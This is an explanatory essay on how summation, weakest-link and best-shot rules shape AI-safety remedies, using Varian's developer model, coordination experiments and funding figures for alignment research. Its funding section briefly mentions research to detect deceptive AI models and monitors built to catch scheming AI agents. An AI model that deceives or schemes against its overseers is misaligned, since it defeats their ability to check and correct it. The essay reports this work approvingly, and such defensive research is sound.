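# Summation, weakest-link and best-shot remedies for structural AI risk

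## How separate efforts combine into a public good

Structural AI risk arises from the incentives and circumstances in which people build or use artificial intelligence (AI), rather than from a single faulty system or ill-intentioned user. The standard example is a race in which each developer fears that a rival will skip careful testing to save time, so they all test less than they would like. Proposals for lowering such risk include shared safety research, a treaty limit on the computation used to train a model, better protection of the files that hold a finished model, and agreements to pause.

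Nearly all of these remedies need effort from more than one party, but they differ in how the efforts combine. Economists use the term "aggregation rule" for the way separate contributions determine the amount of a good that everyone receives. That amount depends on the total of all contributions under the summation rule, on the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule, and on the largest under the best-shot rule. The rule that applies determines who has to contribute to a remedy and how much damage one party does by staying out.

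### Structural risk and free riding

By 2019 many analysts sorted AI risks into misuse by people with bad motives and accidents in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that these categories leave out a good deal because both consider only the last step before the harm. One of their examples is the start of the First World War. On a prominent reading, which historians still dispute, Europe's interlocking railway timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so contributed to a war that grew largely out of defensive moves, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

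A second example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

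Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. That assumption holds under some aggregation rules and fails under others. They also point out that the problem is harder between states than within one, because a legislature or a court can change the incentives of every company at once, but no authority can do the same for governments.

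Safety from a large AI disaster is a public good because nobody can shut other people out of it and one person's enjoyment does not use it up. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, groups it with a stable climate and a low risk of world war. Ocean fish stocks are not a public good because the fish can run out, even though anyone can fish. One person's use of a satellite network takes nothing from another user, but the network is not a public good either, since its owners can exclude people.

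Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others. A company that pays for safety work bears the whole cost but gets only a share of the benefit, and companies that pay nothing benefit too. Blomquist and colleagues therefore expect markets to supply too little safety. They also warn that only part of AI safety fits the definition of a public good well, because companies can keep methods secret and the computing power and specialists the work needs are scarce.

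### The sum, the smallest and the largest

Textbook theory took for granted that contributions simply add up. The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside the usual one. Write x₁ to xₙ for the contributions of n parties and F for the amount of the good that all of them receive:

- summation: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
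- best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper by the economist Varian on the reliability of computer systems, published as a book chapter in 2004, uses city walls to illustrate the sum and the maximum. In the first case, a city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' total work, so their efforts add up. In the second, a city has several walls and only the highest matters. Hirshleifer illustrates the minimum with a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dike along a stretch of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so everybody has only as much protection as that dike gives.

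The island example is flawed, as Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, because an islander can build a dike around her whole plot, including the inland side, and stay dry whatever her neighbour does. If two people split a square island down the middle and both did this, they would need dike equal in length to five sides of the island, while a joint dike around the coast takes four. The joint dike is cheaper, but neither owner depends on the other for protection. The weakest-link rule therefore holds strictly only where nobody can buy separate protection. Whether it holds for AI depends on whether a careful country could shield itself from a disaster that begins elsewhere, and for harms that cross borders easily it probably could not.

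The rules also create different incentives. Brooks reproduces a textbook game that follows the weakest-link rule: two players can each contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives 2 only if both do. If both contribute, each gains 1, but a player who contributes alone loses 1. This is an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if it is confident that the others will. Under the summation rule, suppose each contribution brings 0.75 to both players. Two contributors gain 0.5 each, but whatever the other player does, holding back saves 1 and forgoes only 0.75, so both hold back and gain nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off cooperating. Under the best-shot rule, if one contribution is enough to give both players 2, a lone contributor gains 1 and the other player gains 2, so each hopes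 the other will contribute.

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum made the same distinction for AI in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separating situations in which individual and collective interests diverge from those in which they converge. They find the second kind easier to solve. In their account, races can be of either kind. A race becomes dangerous when a developer's interest in speed conflicts with everyone's interest in safe systems.

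Hirshleifer concluded that a public good is underprovided considerably less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and more under best-shot. Shirking is less tempting under the weakest-link rule because a shirker lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. He thought this explained why people act so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

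Two years later Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, corrected one of his diagrams, which showed the preferences of two people, A and B, under the weakest-link rule. He had drawn the lines that join outcomes A likes equally well with a bend. They should run straight up where A contributes less than B, because a further increase by B does nothing for A. The correction did not change his conclusion that voluntary provision stops at the level the less eager person prefers. The efficient level lies higher, between what the less eager and the more eager person want, and within that range one of them can gain only at the other's expense.

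### Three developers

Varian's model makes it possible to put numbers on all this. Party i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit. P(F) is the probability that the system works, which rises with the combined effort F but by less and less. Party i receives a value vᵢ if the system works, so its expected payoff is

P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

Each party's behaviour turns on its benefit-cost ratio, vᵢ/cᵢ.

Suppose there are three frontier developers, meaning companies or state bodies that train models at or near the highest current capability. Let P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), where P is now the probability of avoiding a disaster and x is effort, and let each unit of effort reduce a developer's payoff by 1. The value v that a developer places on safety is 2 for the low developer, 5 for the middle one and 10 for the top one. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A developer on its own would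 add effort until the marginal benefit, v·e^(−x), fell to 1, which happens at x = ln v. That is 0.69 for the low developer, 1.61 for the middle one and 2.30 for the top one.

**Summation.** Only the top developer contributes. It supplies 2.30 and P reaches 0.90. Suppose that the middle developer starts by supplying 1.61. Extra effort is then worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 per unit to the top developer, twice what it costs, so the top developer adds some. This makes the middle developer's last units worth less than they cost, so it withdraws them, and the process continues until the top developer supplies all the effort. At 2.30, another unit is worth only 0.5 to the middle developer and 0.2 to the low one. Varian's general result is that the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio determines reliability and all the others free ride on it.

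Someone who counted all 17 units of value at stake would continue to ln 17 = 2.83, for a P of 0.94. The shortfall lowers the three developers' joint payoff by only about 0.17, from a possible 13.17. The wrong developer can also end up doing the work. If the middle developer could do it for 0.6 a unit, its ratio of value to cost would be 8.3, still below the top developer's 10, so the top developer would keep doing the work at 1 a unit.

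If the low developer supplies one unit anyway, out of conscience, the top developer cuts its own effort from 2.30 to 1.30 and the total stays at 2.30. The avalanche assumption of Zwetsloot and Dafoe then holds exactly, since one party's better behaviour leaves the risk unchanged. The total would rise only if one party were willing to supply more than 2.30 on its own.

Varian notes that free riding this extreme is a known feature of payoffs of this form, in which effort has a constant price and nobody runs short of money. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, analyse the standard model, in which people divide a limited income between the public good and private spending, and several people can contribute at once. A version of the neutrality still holds in that model, in that moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total contribution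 unchanged as long as the same people go on contributing.

In the weakest-link case, effort above the minimum is wasted. Any common level from 0 to 0.69 is an equilibrium, a state in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. That includes zero, because if two developers do nothing, the third has no reason to act. Above 0.69, the low developer gains by reducing its effort. The best outcome that can last without an agreement is therefore 0.69 each, with P at 0.50. The optimum is 1.73 each, with P at 0.82. This optimum is lower than the summation optimum because each extra unit of protection requires a unit of effort from all three developers.

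This runs against Hirshleifer's conclusion that the weakest-link rule softens the shortfall. The developers reach 40 per cent of the optimal effort here, against 81 per cent under summation. Their unequal values explain the difference. If all three had a value of 10, the best weakest-link equilibrium would be 2.30 each, which is also the optimum. Under summation, the total would stay at 2.30 while the optimum rose to 3.40. Varian proves that the best weakest-link equilibrium matches the optimum whenever the parties are identical, however many there are. Hirshleifer's result is best read as applying to parties that care to a similar degree.

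Raising each developer's safety from 0.69 to 1.73 would cut the low developer's payoff from 0.31 to −0.09, leaving it worse off than with no safety at all. The other two would together gain 2.77, about seven times the low developer's loss, so they could compensate it and still be better off. This example illustrates the stretch of conflict in Hirshleifer's corrected diagram.

If a fourth developer that values safety at only 1.2 enters, nothing changes under summation, and the top developer still supplies 2.30. Under the weakest-link rule, each developer's contribution in the best equilibrium falls from 0.69 to 0.18 and P falls from 0.50 to 0.17, which reduces the top developer's payoff from 4.31 to 1.48. Varian shows a more general pattern when parties' costs vary randomly. As the number of parties grows, reliability rises under summation, where the lowest-cost contributor sets the level,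 and falls under the weakest-link rule, where the highest-cost contributor does.

The simplest way to add a race to this model is to raise the cost of effort, since each month of testing also lets rivals gain ground. Doubling the cost to 2 for the original three developers lowers the summation total from 2.30 to 1.61. The weakest-link level falls to zero, because the low developer at best breaks even on its first small amount of effort. This is a crude model, since the cost in a real race depends on what rivals do, and if all the developers slowed down together, none would lose ground.

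### Two equilibria under the best-shot rule

With these numbers, the best-shot case has more than one possible outcome. In one, the top developer supplies 2.30 and the others contribute nothing. Varian describes only this outcome. He briefly treats the best-shot case as equivalent to the summation case, with only the party that has the highest benefit-cost ratio contributing.

Suppose only the largest effort counts and the middle developer supplies 1.61, which puts P at 0.80. The top developer gets 10 × 0.80 = 8 if it supplies nothing. If it acts, it has to supply the full 2.30 itself, because it cannot build on the middle developer's work, and it ends with 10 × 0.90 − 2.30 = 6.70. So it supplies nothing, and the middle developer, with nobody else working, has no reason to stop. Under summation, this arrangement would not last, because the top developer could add 0.69 to the 1.61 already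 supplied and end with 8.31.

The low developer could not be the one that does the work while the top developer rests. Its effort of 0.69 gives a P of only 0.50, so the top developer would get 5 by resting and would do better by acting. In this example, the top developer rests only if the party doing the work values safety at about 3.03 or more.

Jhang-Li (2006), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a set of lecture slides on Varian's paper, gives the condition for two parties: the second equilibrium exists if the keener party does better by enjoying the other's effort than by making its own. Cornes and Hartley prove the corresponding theorem for any number of players in their model with incomes. They call a player potentially active if the level she would choose alone is high enough to keep everyone else idle, and they find exactly one equilibrium for each such player. In their example,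 two players have the same tastes, and both are potentially active unless one has more than twice the other's income. With incomes of 8 each, whoever contributes gives 4 and ends with a payoff of 16, while the idler gets 32. If the expected contributor instead gives 4 of her income to the other player, incomes become 4 and 12, and only the richer player is potentially active. The payoffs are then 24 and 36, so both players are better off, and only one equilibrium remains.

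Best-shot is the riskier rule in Varian's model. It can settle on the middle developer's 1.61 when the optimum is 2.83, which fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that best-shot makes the shortfall worse. Two developers may also duplicate each other's work, or each may wait for the other to act.

| Rule | What the developers supply | P | Optimum | P at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | top 2.30, others 0 | 0.90 | 2.83 in total | 0.94 |
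| Weakest link | 0.69 each at best, possibly 0 | 0.50 at best | 1.73 each | 0.82 |
| Best shot | top 2.30 alone, or middle 1.61 alone | 0.90 or 0.80 | 2.83 from one developer | 0.94 |

Varian's equivalence does hold when the parties move in turn and can see what the others have done. With only the middle and top developers, if the top one moves first, it can commit to doing nothing. The middle developer then supplies 1.61, and the top developer gets a payoff of 8 instead of 6.70, whether efforts add up or only the largest counts. Varian advises making the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first. Here that is the middle developer, which then does nothing while the top developer supplies 2.30. Under the weakest-link rule, taking turns only helps, because a first mover who expects the others to match its effort has no reason to start low, and the outcome is the best of the possible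 equilibria. Varian also extends the model to legal liability and to an attacker who works against the defenders.

### Rules between the extremes

Few real goods follow the pure minimum or the pure maximum. A low dike may let in some water before it lets in the whole sea. In his 1985 note Hirshleifer suggested ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smaller ones more weight. With equal weights this is summation, and with all the weight on the smallest it is the weakest-link rule. Cornes and Hartley work with a formula that covers both sides, which economists call a constant-elasticity function:

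F = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The numbers a₁ to aₙ are weights for the parties, and ρ (rho) controls how easily one party's effort can stand in for another's. If all the weights are 1, the formula is plain addition at ρ = 1, approaches the minimum as ρ falls towards minus infinity, and approaches the maximum as ρ grows without limit. Values of ρ below 1 give weaker-link rules, in which the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count, and values above 1 give better-shot rules, in which the largest counts most.

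With three contributions of 1, 2 and 3 and ρ = −1, raising the smallest by one unit adds 0.20 to F, while raising the largest by one unit adds 0.03. At ρ = 2, the same changes add 0.38 and 0.84.

The sign of ρ matters a great deal in treaty design. Negative values and values between 0 and 1 both give weaker-link rules, in which the smallest contribution carries extra weight. When ρ is negative, a single party that contributes nothing brings F to zero, however much the others contribute. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the others still produce something without that party.

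Cornes and Hartley find that weaker-link rules have a single equilibrium, so even a slight softening of the pure minimum replaces its many equilibria with one. Varian and Hirshleifer both choose the best weakest-link equilibrium, because everybody prefers it. Cornes and Hartley instead select one by letting ρ fall towards minus infinity, and the equilibrium they reach is not always the best. In their example, three identical players who care equally about the public good and their private spending each give a quarter of their income, whereas in the best equilibrium they give half. The 0.69 in the three-developer example may therefore be too optimistic, though Harrison and Hirshleifer report in *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989) that laboratory subjects who moved in turn behaved much as theory predicts.

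Better-shot rules usually have several equilibria. Cornes and Hartley show that, for one common type of preference, these equilibria are exactly those of the pure best-shot game once ρ passes some critical value, and each has a single contributor. At somewhat lower values, an equilibrium can have several contributors. If one group of contributors is a subset of another, the smaller group supplies more of the good, and everyone outside it is content not to contribute.

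Institutions can improve on these outcomes. Arce and Sandler show in *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) that self-enforcing arrangements for weaker-link goods can leave every party better off than if each chose separately. They find that the right institution also increases cooperation on better-shot goods.

### Sorting AI safety work

In their primer for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, de Neufville and Baum observed that collective action on AI depends on whether a good requires one actor or some combination of actors. Blomquist and colleagues later matched kinds of safety work to the summation, weakest-link and best-shot rules.

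One proposal classes the joint development of standards for assessing AI safety as summation, which it calls "aggregate efforts". It asks policymakers to secure broad participation, partly to prevent "regulatory flight", the movement of AI developers to places with lighter rules. It classes basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link goods, needed in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, and compares them to disease surveillance, because an outbreak in one country can reach all the others. It classes breakthroughs in robustness and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system has a stated property) as single-best-shot goods, and would concentrate resources on a few hard technical problems and then spread the solutions.

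The report also borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, a party or set of parties with enough to gain that it provides a public good whatever the others do. The top developer in the example is in that position under summation. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might contribute to AI safety in this way, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests. But they add that powers acting separately may also intensify the race.

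These classes are a useful first sorting, but some remedies don't fit neatly into one. A breakthrough in verification is a best-shot good when it is discovered, but it protects nobody until developers use it, and use may follow a different rule. The weakest-link class is too broad if it treats every jurisdiction equally. The report itself says that most risks may originate in a handful of countries, and a country that cannot train or run a dangerous model has little effect on overall safety. Cornes and Hartley's formula with unequal weights would describe this better than a plain minimum.

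Of the three classes, summation has the example that fits it least well. Blomquist and colleagues compare joint safety standards to the control of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in aerosols and refrigerators that damage the ozone layer. A tonne of these gases does the same harm whoever releases it, so the cuts add up. Yet they say the effort required "comprehensive participation from producing and consuming nations", which sounds much more like a weakest-link problem.

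Both descriptions can be right, because production can move. Suppose ten countries each produce one unit of the gas and nine of them stop. If the tenth carries on as before, output falls from 10 to 1, which is nine tenths of the reduction that all ten could achieve. If half of the lost production moves to the tenth country, output falls only to 5.5. If all of it moves, output stays at 10 and the nine countries' cuts do not reduce the total. The chemistry is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from how easily production can shift to a country outside the agreement. For AI, the report warns of this shift as "regulatory flight".

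## What people did in laboratory games under each rule

When a rule allows several equilibria, theory alone cannot determine which one people will reach. Standard models also assume that people care only about their own payoffs. Economists have examined both points by paying volunteers, usually students, to play games based on the three rules.

Harrison and Hirshleifer compared the three rules in *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods*. Players either moved in turn or, in the sealed-bid version, all chose at the same time. When players moved in turn, their choices strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules, including its prediction that free riding would be least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under best-shot. Sealed-bid players made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

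The gap is easy to understand for the weakest-link rule, at least. A player who moves second can see how much effort is worth matching, while a player who can't see the other's choice has to guess and wastes any effort above the other's. Harrison and Hirshleifer offered the weakest-link rule as one reason why people free ride far less than textbook theory predicts. But two people taking turns is about the easiest setting for cooperation, and larger groups did much worse in later experiments.

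### Who does the work under best-shot

In Harrison and Hirshleifer's two-player best-shot game, theory predicts that the first player gives nothing and the second contributes everything. Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, compared it with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Theory predicts a very unequal result there too, but responders tend to refuse offers below about 30 per cent, and the most common offer is half. In the best-shot game, players commonly do reach the unequal result that theory predicts.

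Prasnikar and Roth explained the difference between the ultimatum and best-shot games by what happens when the first player is generous. A generous offer in the ultimatum game is safer because the responder loses more by refusing it. A generous contribution in the best-shot game gives the second player a reason not to contribute, so the first player soon learns to give nothing.

Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, tested this explanation on 126 students at the University of Wisconsin. The players, called Red and Blue, bought units of a public good at 10 cents each. Red valued the good slightly more and would have bought nine units alone, while Blue would have bought eight. The best total for the pair was 17. Each student played 14 rounds of one of three games, with a new random partner each round.

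| Game | Predicted purchases | Play at the prediction, last five rounds | Average amount supplied, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation, both choose at once | Red 9, Blue 0 | 1% | 7.16 |
| Summation, Red moves first | Red 0, Blue 8 | 17% | 6.55 |
| Best-shot, Red moves first | Red 0, Blue 8 | 61% | 7.33 |

In all three games, a contribution by one player weakens the other's reason to contribute, so on Prasnikar and Roth's account play in all three should have settled at the predicted outcome, but it did so only in the best-shot game. Andreoni and his co-authors concluded that people resist an unequal outcome when they can see an alternative that is more equal and better for the player who is losing out. If Red and Blue buy four units each, they have eight under summation but only four under best-shot, where sharing the work wastes half the money.

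Blue, the player with less to gain, therefore ended up doing the work. At the predicted outcome, Blue earned 35 cents a round and Red earned $1.14. This is the second equilibrium of the three-developer example, in which the middle developer works and the top one rests. Moving first let Red commit to it.

Some pairs also duplicated effort. Red players bought an average of 2.36 units over the session, and half of their purchases were of one unit or none. Buying one or two units was useless, because Blue's best reply was still to buy eight. The waste shrank with practice, and in the last five rounds 16 of the 21 Red players averaged less than one unit. Blue could always see Red's choice before deciding, whereas two laboratories working on the same problem in secret would be unable to adjust to each other.

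In the last five rounds of each of the three games, players supplied well under half of the optimal 17 units, so the total shortfall was similar. These results give little support to Hirshleifer's claim that best-shot produces more free riding than summation, although the theory predicted nearly the same supply under both rules for players this alike.

### Large groups fall to the lowest effort

The best-known weakest-link experiment comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to each other, and received in dollars

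0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60.

Each student earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and 70 cents if everybody chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everybody chooses it, and all the players prefer the equilibrium at 7, so nobody has an interest in free riding.

Groups of 14 to 16 students nevertheless did very badly over ten rounds, even though they heard the group's lowest effort after each one. Their first choices were widely scattered. After the third round the minimum was 1 in all seven groups, and by the tenth 72 per cent of the students were choosing 1. A student who then moved alone from 1 to 2 would pay 10 cents more without raising the minimum. Even if 14 students out of 15 moved to 7 together, each of them would earn 10 cents instead of 70.

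The students understood the game well enough. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, points to a variant in which effort cost nothing, so choosing 7 carried no risk. There, 84 per cent chose 7 at once and 96 per cent by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent of the same students were choosing 1 within five rounds. Crawford attributes the collapse to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the other players will do.

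Van Huyck and his co-authors then split the students into pairs and kept the payoffs the same. Of the students who kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, but efforts showed no clear trend among students who changed partners every round.

Choosing high effort is riskier in a larger group. Suppose a player is choosing between effort 7 and effort 1. Effort 1 pays 70 cents for certain. Effort 7 pays $1.30 if all the others choose 7, and 10 cents if any of them chooses 1. The average payoffs are equal when there is a 50 per cent chance that all the others choose 7. In a pair, the player therefore needs to be only 50 per cent sure that their partner will choose 7. In a group of 16, they need to be 95 per cent sure of each of the other 15, if the others decide independently.

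Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several experiments with games of this type. The table gives each group's lowest effort in the fifth round, and its last column applies the calculation above to each group size.

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 1 | Confidence needed in each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
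| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 87% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the damage occurs as groups grow from two players to six, which is roughly the number of parties to expect in an agreement among frontier developers. The samples are small, but the direction of the effect is clear.

Group size alone does not cause the collapse. Van Huyck and his co-authors also ran games with groups of nine in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Those groups stayed close to their first-round median. One cautious player can pull down the minimum but has little effect on the median, which is some encouragement for remedies that follow a weaker-link rule.

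### What brought effort back up

Choosing the high effort is worthwhile for a player if the probability that all the others will choose it is at least the cost of a unit of effort divided by the gain from raising the minimum by one unit. In van Huyck's game that threshold is 0.10 / 0.20, or a half. Doubling the gain to 0.40 would lower it to a quarter. In a group of four, the probability needed for each other player would then fall from 79 to 63 per cent. A bonus for raising the group's minimum should therefore encourage high effort.

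In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper set a game in a company whose employees earn more if all of them work hard. The reward for coordinating was low at first, and play typically sank to an inefficient level. Raising the reward improved coordination, but large increases worked no better than small ones, which one would not expect from the arithmetic about confidence. Perhaps the change itself mattered most, because it gave everybody a reason to try again at the same time. Cutting the reward later had little effect on groups that had already reached a higher level, so a temporary subsidy might be enough.

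Weber tried building large groups slowly. Five groups of twelve that played together from the start all fell to a minimum of 1. Twelve other sessions started with two students, who played for five or six rounds before the others joined, nearly always one at a time, until all twelve were playing. In nine of these sessions, the newcomers knew the minimum in every earlier round. Three of these groups held the minimum at 7 up to twelve players, two more kept it at 3 or 5 for several rounds, and the other four fell to 1. In the three sessions where newcomers knew nothing about the earlier rounds, the minimum had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members.

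Slow growth is a fragile remedy. If each session is cautiously counted as one observation, the advantage over the control groups is significant only at the 10 per cent level in a one-sided test. People are also bad at judging the pace. Weber describes a further experiment in which one student in each group acted as manager and decided when to add players. All four managers added players too quickly, and the minimum fell. Two of them started again more slowly and reached twelve players with minimums of 6 and 7.

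Letting players choose their partners has worked better. In experiments by the economist Riedl and his co-authors, both medium-sized and large groups reached the fully efficient outcome when players had this choice, and welfare was 40 to 60 per cent higher than in games without it. In the early rounds, players who worked hard excluded those who did not, and the excluded players learned to work hard.

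Both remedies are weaker when the danger crosses borders. Weber's students sat idle until they joined, and their absence did not lower the others' payoffs. Riedl's players could cut off a low contributor, whose low effort then no longer hurt them. A frontier developer that stays outside an agreement, or is expelled from one, goes on training models, and an accident there can harm everyone. Starting with two or three careful companies and admitting others as they see the record is still a sensible way to build trust. But the safety of the whole stays at the level of the careless outsider unless the members can shield themselves from it.

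According to Weber, earlier experiments showed that communication improves coordination in small groups, but that large groups still have difficulty coordinating even when they can communicate.

### When costs are private

In most of these games, everyone knew everyone else's payoffs, which companies and governments usually don't. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, worked out what theory predicts for the weakest-link rule when each party knows only its own cost of effort. Their motivating case is two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will go to whichever source is less well guarded.

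Contributing nothing is always an equilibrium in the model, as it is when costs are known. Even the best equilibrium is inefficient. A country with low costs holds back because its extra effort would be wasted if another country had high costs, and the others hold back for the same reason.

One example shows how quickly this gets worse as countries join. A protection level of G has value G − G²/2, so a country with a unit cost of c would like G = 1 − c. Costs lie between 0 and 1, and the chance that a country's cost is below c is c^t. At t = 1/4 the average cost is 0.2. Expected protection in the best equilibrium is then 0.60 with two countries, 0.40 with three, 0.20 with four and zero with five. If all the costs were public, expected protection with two to five countries would be 0.67, 0.57, 0.50 and 0.44.

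Barbieri and Malueg show that the parties can close this gap by telling each other their exact costs before they act, and that honesty is then an equilibrium. The party with the highest cost sets the level of protection for all, because the others want at least as much protection as it does. If it exaggerates its cost, it gets less protection than it wants, and if it understates its cost, it gains nothing, because it would still choose the same effort. Honesty is not an equilibrium when a party can report only whether its situation is favourable or not. This is probably because each party wants the others to think its costs are low, so that the others will do more.

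The result depends on the parties not being rivals. A company that wants its competitors to slow down has other reasons to mislead them about its costs.

### From students to companies and states

The most obvious difference between these games and AI development is the stakes, since a student in van Huyck's experiment could earn at most about $35 in two hours. Evidence from ultimatum games is partly reassuring. The usual offers are much the same for sums from $1 to $100, although with repetition people refuse unequal offers less often when the sums are large. In the minimum-effort game, multiplying every payoff by a million doesn't change the confidence a player needs that everyone else will work hard, which stays at one half as long as players weigh only average gains. A company that could go bankrupt if it worked hard while others didn't would want more assurance than that.

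Frontier developers face the same rivals for years, so they resemble the fixed pairs that did well more than the strangers who drifted. But the students heard the true minimum after every round, and a bad round cost them cents. Developers can't readily see how carefully a rival tests its models, and one bad round might be a disaster. In four of Weber's nine sessions with informed newcomers, the minimum fell in one of the last two rounds, when players had little future left to protect. A developer that expects to gain a decisive lead soon may see its own position similarly.

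In the minimum-effort games, every player had the same payoffs and wanted everyone to choose 7, so the games did not test the effect of unequal size. Among the three developers in the earlier example, more trust could raise effort only to the level the low developer wants, and raising it further would still require compensating that developer.

The most serious omission is any gain from defecting. In van Huyck's game, a student who shirks never does better than if everyone had worked hard, whereas a company that cuts its testing may take customers from those that don't. Suppose a player earned an extra s for every level by which its effort fell below the lowest effort among the others. With everyone at 7, a player who dropped to 6 would lose 10 cents from the lower minimum, net of the effort it saved, and gain s. If s is below 10 cents, everyone choosing 7 is still an equilibrium, and bonuses,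 slow growth or a promise to match the others' effort can help players reach it. If s is above 10 cents, effort 1 is the best choice whatever the others do, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

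## Shared safety research

Published safety research is the obvious candidate for the summation rule. If a laboratory publishes a way to detect deception by an AI model, every developer can use the method and other researchers can improve it. A careless developer can reduce a weakest-link remedy to its own level, but it cannot undo research that another laboratory has published. Because safety research does not depend on any one party, everyone can hope that somebody else will pay for it.

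### Pooled funds and a shared agenda

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project began in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, bringing the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60 of the applications, at an average of about £450,000 each.

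The money went to very different kinds of work. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI. The teams won their grants only in February, so there is little output to judge yet.

A second round was due to open in the summer of 2026, according to the UK government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). That plan seems to have changed. AISI says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

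The AI Safety Fund is older and smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set it up in October 2023 with several philanthropic partners. The Forum puts the fund's size at more than $10 million (*AI Safety Fund*). In December 2025, it reported that the second of the fund's two rounds gave over $5 million to 11 of more than 100 applicants (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme. Earlier money from the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test (*Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*), which bears on whether frontier models could help malicious people do dangerous work with viruses.

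Researchers can also pool their judgement about what to study. In May 2026, more than 100 people met in Singapore to update a list of research priorities drawn up at a 2025 meeting. They came from 13 countries and included staff of frontier developers, government institutes and universities. The list covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use and preparing society for failures. It has no budget, but it may stop funders from all backing the same work.

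The Singapore participants also looked for research that rivals lose little by sharing, such as risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some ways of verifying compliance. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information. They also warned that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so new methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. Research may add up across laboratories, but each developer still has to apply the results to its own systems.

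### How much the world spends

There is no reliable world total for spending on safety research, because developers do not usually publish what they spend in-house. The two funds total roughly $50 million over several years. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field on the forum LessWrong, puts funding for governance work at $18.4 million in 2023, up from $0.4 million in 2018. These figures exclude technical research.

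Estimates of what would be worth spending are far larger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, spending 5 per cent of output every year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his fuller model, spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

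One per cent of US output is about $300 billion a year. Jones counts every way of reducing the risk, not just research, and his answer depends on assumptions that nobody can check. Still, the two funds together amount to about one six-thousandth of that $300 billion.

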